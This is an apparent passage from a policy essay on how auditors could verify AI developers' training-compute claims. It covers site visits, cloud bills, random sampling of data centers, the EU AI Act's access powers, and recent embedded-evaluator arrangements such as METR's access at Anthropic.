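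An auditor can't answer the question from the electricity meter either. As in the earlier example, higher utilisation may raise electricity use by less than a small error in the assumed power of each accelerator would change the estimate.

Gas use is easier to convert into emissions than accelerator-hours are to convert into compute, because a given amount of gas releases about the same CO2 whoever burns it, while the useful calculation done in an accelerator-hour varies widely. The main uncertainty in a compute audit is therefore the conversion factor, which the developer supplies.

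Cloud bills could still justify a waiver for small claims. Even at 100% utilisation, accelerators of this type need about 2.8 million hours to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the developer's bills from all suppliers total fewer hours than that, no mistake about utilisation could put the model over the threshold. The limit falls to 1.4 million hours if the chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Such a waiver would resemble the EU's easier treatment of installations with low emissions. The auditor would have to be sure that it had seen every bill, which is the same problem as the food factory's second gas contract.

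For larger claims, neither the bills nor a visit can establish past utilisation, so it makes more sense to check the equipment and the utilisation separately. For the equipment, the auditor could adopt the AVR's condition for unmanned sites, which requires evidence that nothing has changed since an earlier inspection. Regular signed reports from the same 10,000 chips, trustworthy footage and steady electricity use would be better evidence than the dated photographs that the AVR accepts. For utilisation, the auditor needs the training code, the model's size and the amount of training data every year, whether or not it visits the site.

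On that basis, the auditor could reasonably skip visits to the unchanged site in years 2 and 3. If the developer refused to share the code and model details, a site visit couldn't replace them.

### Objections to attendance

Visitors to the data center floor can't see the model's code, training data or weights (its learned parameters), though developers may worry that they will learn other trade secrets, such as the network layout or cooling system design. Secrecy is a poor reason to prefer remote evidence, because a remote check of utilisation exposes more valuable information than a count of servers does. The auditor could also agree to report only whether its sample matched the register. For staff interviews, Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the questions to a narrow scope that both sides have agreed on.

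A visitor could also plant a device or damage equipment. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear arms control, host representatives accompany inspectors at all times. Cankaya suggests that a state could also require inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch each other. Monitoring devices carry security risks too, since they stay in the building for years. Baker and colleagues warn that a tap or sensor could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage, and suggest that the data center's owner take apart a random sample. A company that fears spies might reasonably prefer an escorted one-day visit to installed monitoring devices.

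A developer that rents computing may have no legal right to bring an auditor into the cloud company's building, where other customers' machines may stand in the same hall. The developer could negotiate that right in its contract. The cloud company could also pay for one inspection and share the result with all its customers, much as DNV counts one office visit toward a shipping company's entire fleet.

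If the developer uses many sites, the auditor may have to choose among them at random. Suppose it visits three out of ten. If one site has an undeclared hall, there is a 30% chance that the auditor goes there. If three sites have undeclared halls, there is a 71% chance that it visits at least one of them. The auditor would have to rely on bills and other records for the sites it doesn't visit.

Cost is a weaker objection for large data centers. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for an Nvidia H100, so 20,000 of them would cost $600 million. Even a $100,000 visit would cost less than 0.02% of that. Cankaya wants a monitoring system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%, which would still be $6 million here. A shortage of qualified auditors seems more likely than the travel budget to limit the number of visits.

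Auditors also don't have to visit every site every year to deter cheating. Cankaya draws on a principle from computer security that cheating is unprofitable if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a developer could save 6 million euros by hiding compute but would lose 60 million if caught, a detection chance above 10% would be enough in theory. In practice, a company might underestimate the risk or expect a smaller fine.

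Training has often ended before the auditor arrives, which is the objection I find hardest to answer. The best reply is to send the auditor earlier. A developer already has to notify the Commission when it learns that a model will cross the EU threshold, and the largest training runs tend to last for months. An auditor appointed at that point could visit during the run, compare the job logs with what the machines are doing, and measure the power of a few racks. If the run is already over, the auditor can still check the equipment but should spend most of its time on the records.

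### What access auditors have now

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models mostly suit remote checks. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, let the Commission evaluate a model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including its source code, but neither article mentions entry to a data center. The source code could help the Commission check utilisation and number formats, but the Commission would have to rely on records or the developer's cooperation to learn whether a data hall was missing from the register.

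The same question matters for state legislation on AI audits, such as Illinois SB 315 and California's proposals on AI auditors. Requiring a developer to hire an auditor, or approving a list of auditors, doesn't let an auditor into a data center unless the law or the audit contract also gives a right of entry. If the developer rents its machines, that right would also have to bind the cloud company.

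Leading developers in the United States have also made voluntary commitments. An accord presented at the White House on 29 September 2026 encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). This wording doesn't commit companies to letting auditors into data centers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and which risks they investigate.

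Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by promising to accept "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first and will pay it directly for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group. Emissions verifiers also depend on fees from the companies they check, but they must follow legal rules on independence, and an accreditation body supervises them. A group of evaluators has called for a ban on other significant business between an embedded evaluator and the developer it assesses.

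Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October 2026 that Anthropic has given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and broad access to its internal systems. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. The reported terms don't mention entry to data centers.

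OpenAI had not yet announced comparable terms when CNBC reported that the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors. CNBC also reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason, other employees may now be less willing to tell an auditor about an undeclared training run in an interview.

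METR's access also excludes the model's architecture. If that exclusion covers the number of parameters, METR can't check a compute claim against the size of the model and its training data. METR might still find job logs in the internal systems, but it would need Anthropic's permission to compare them with the machines in the data center.
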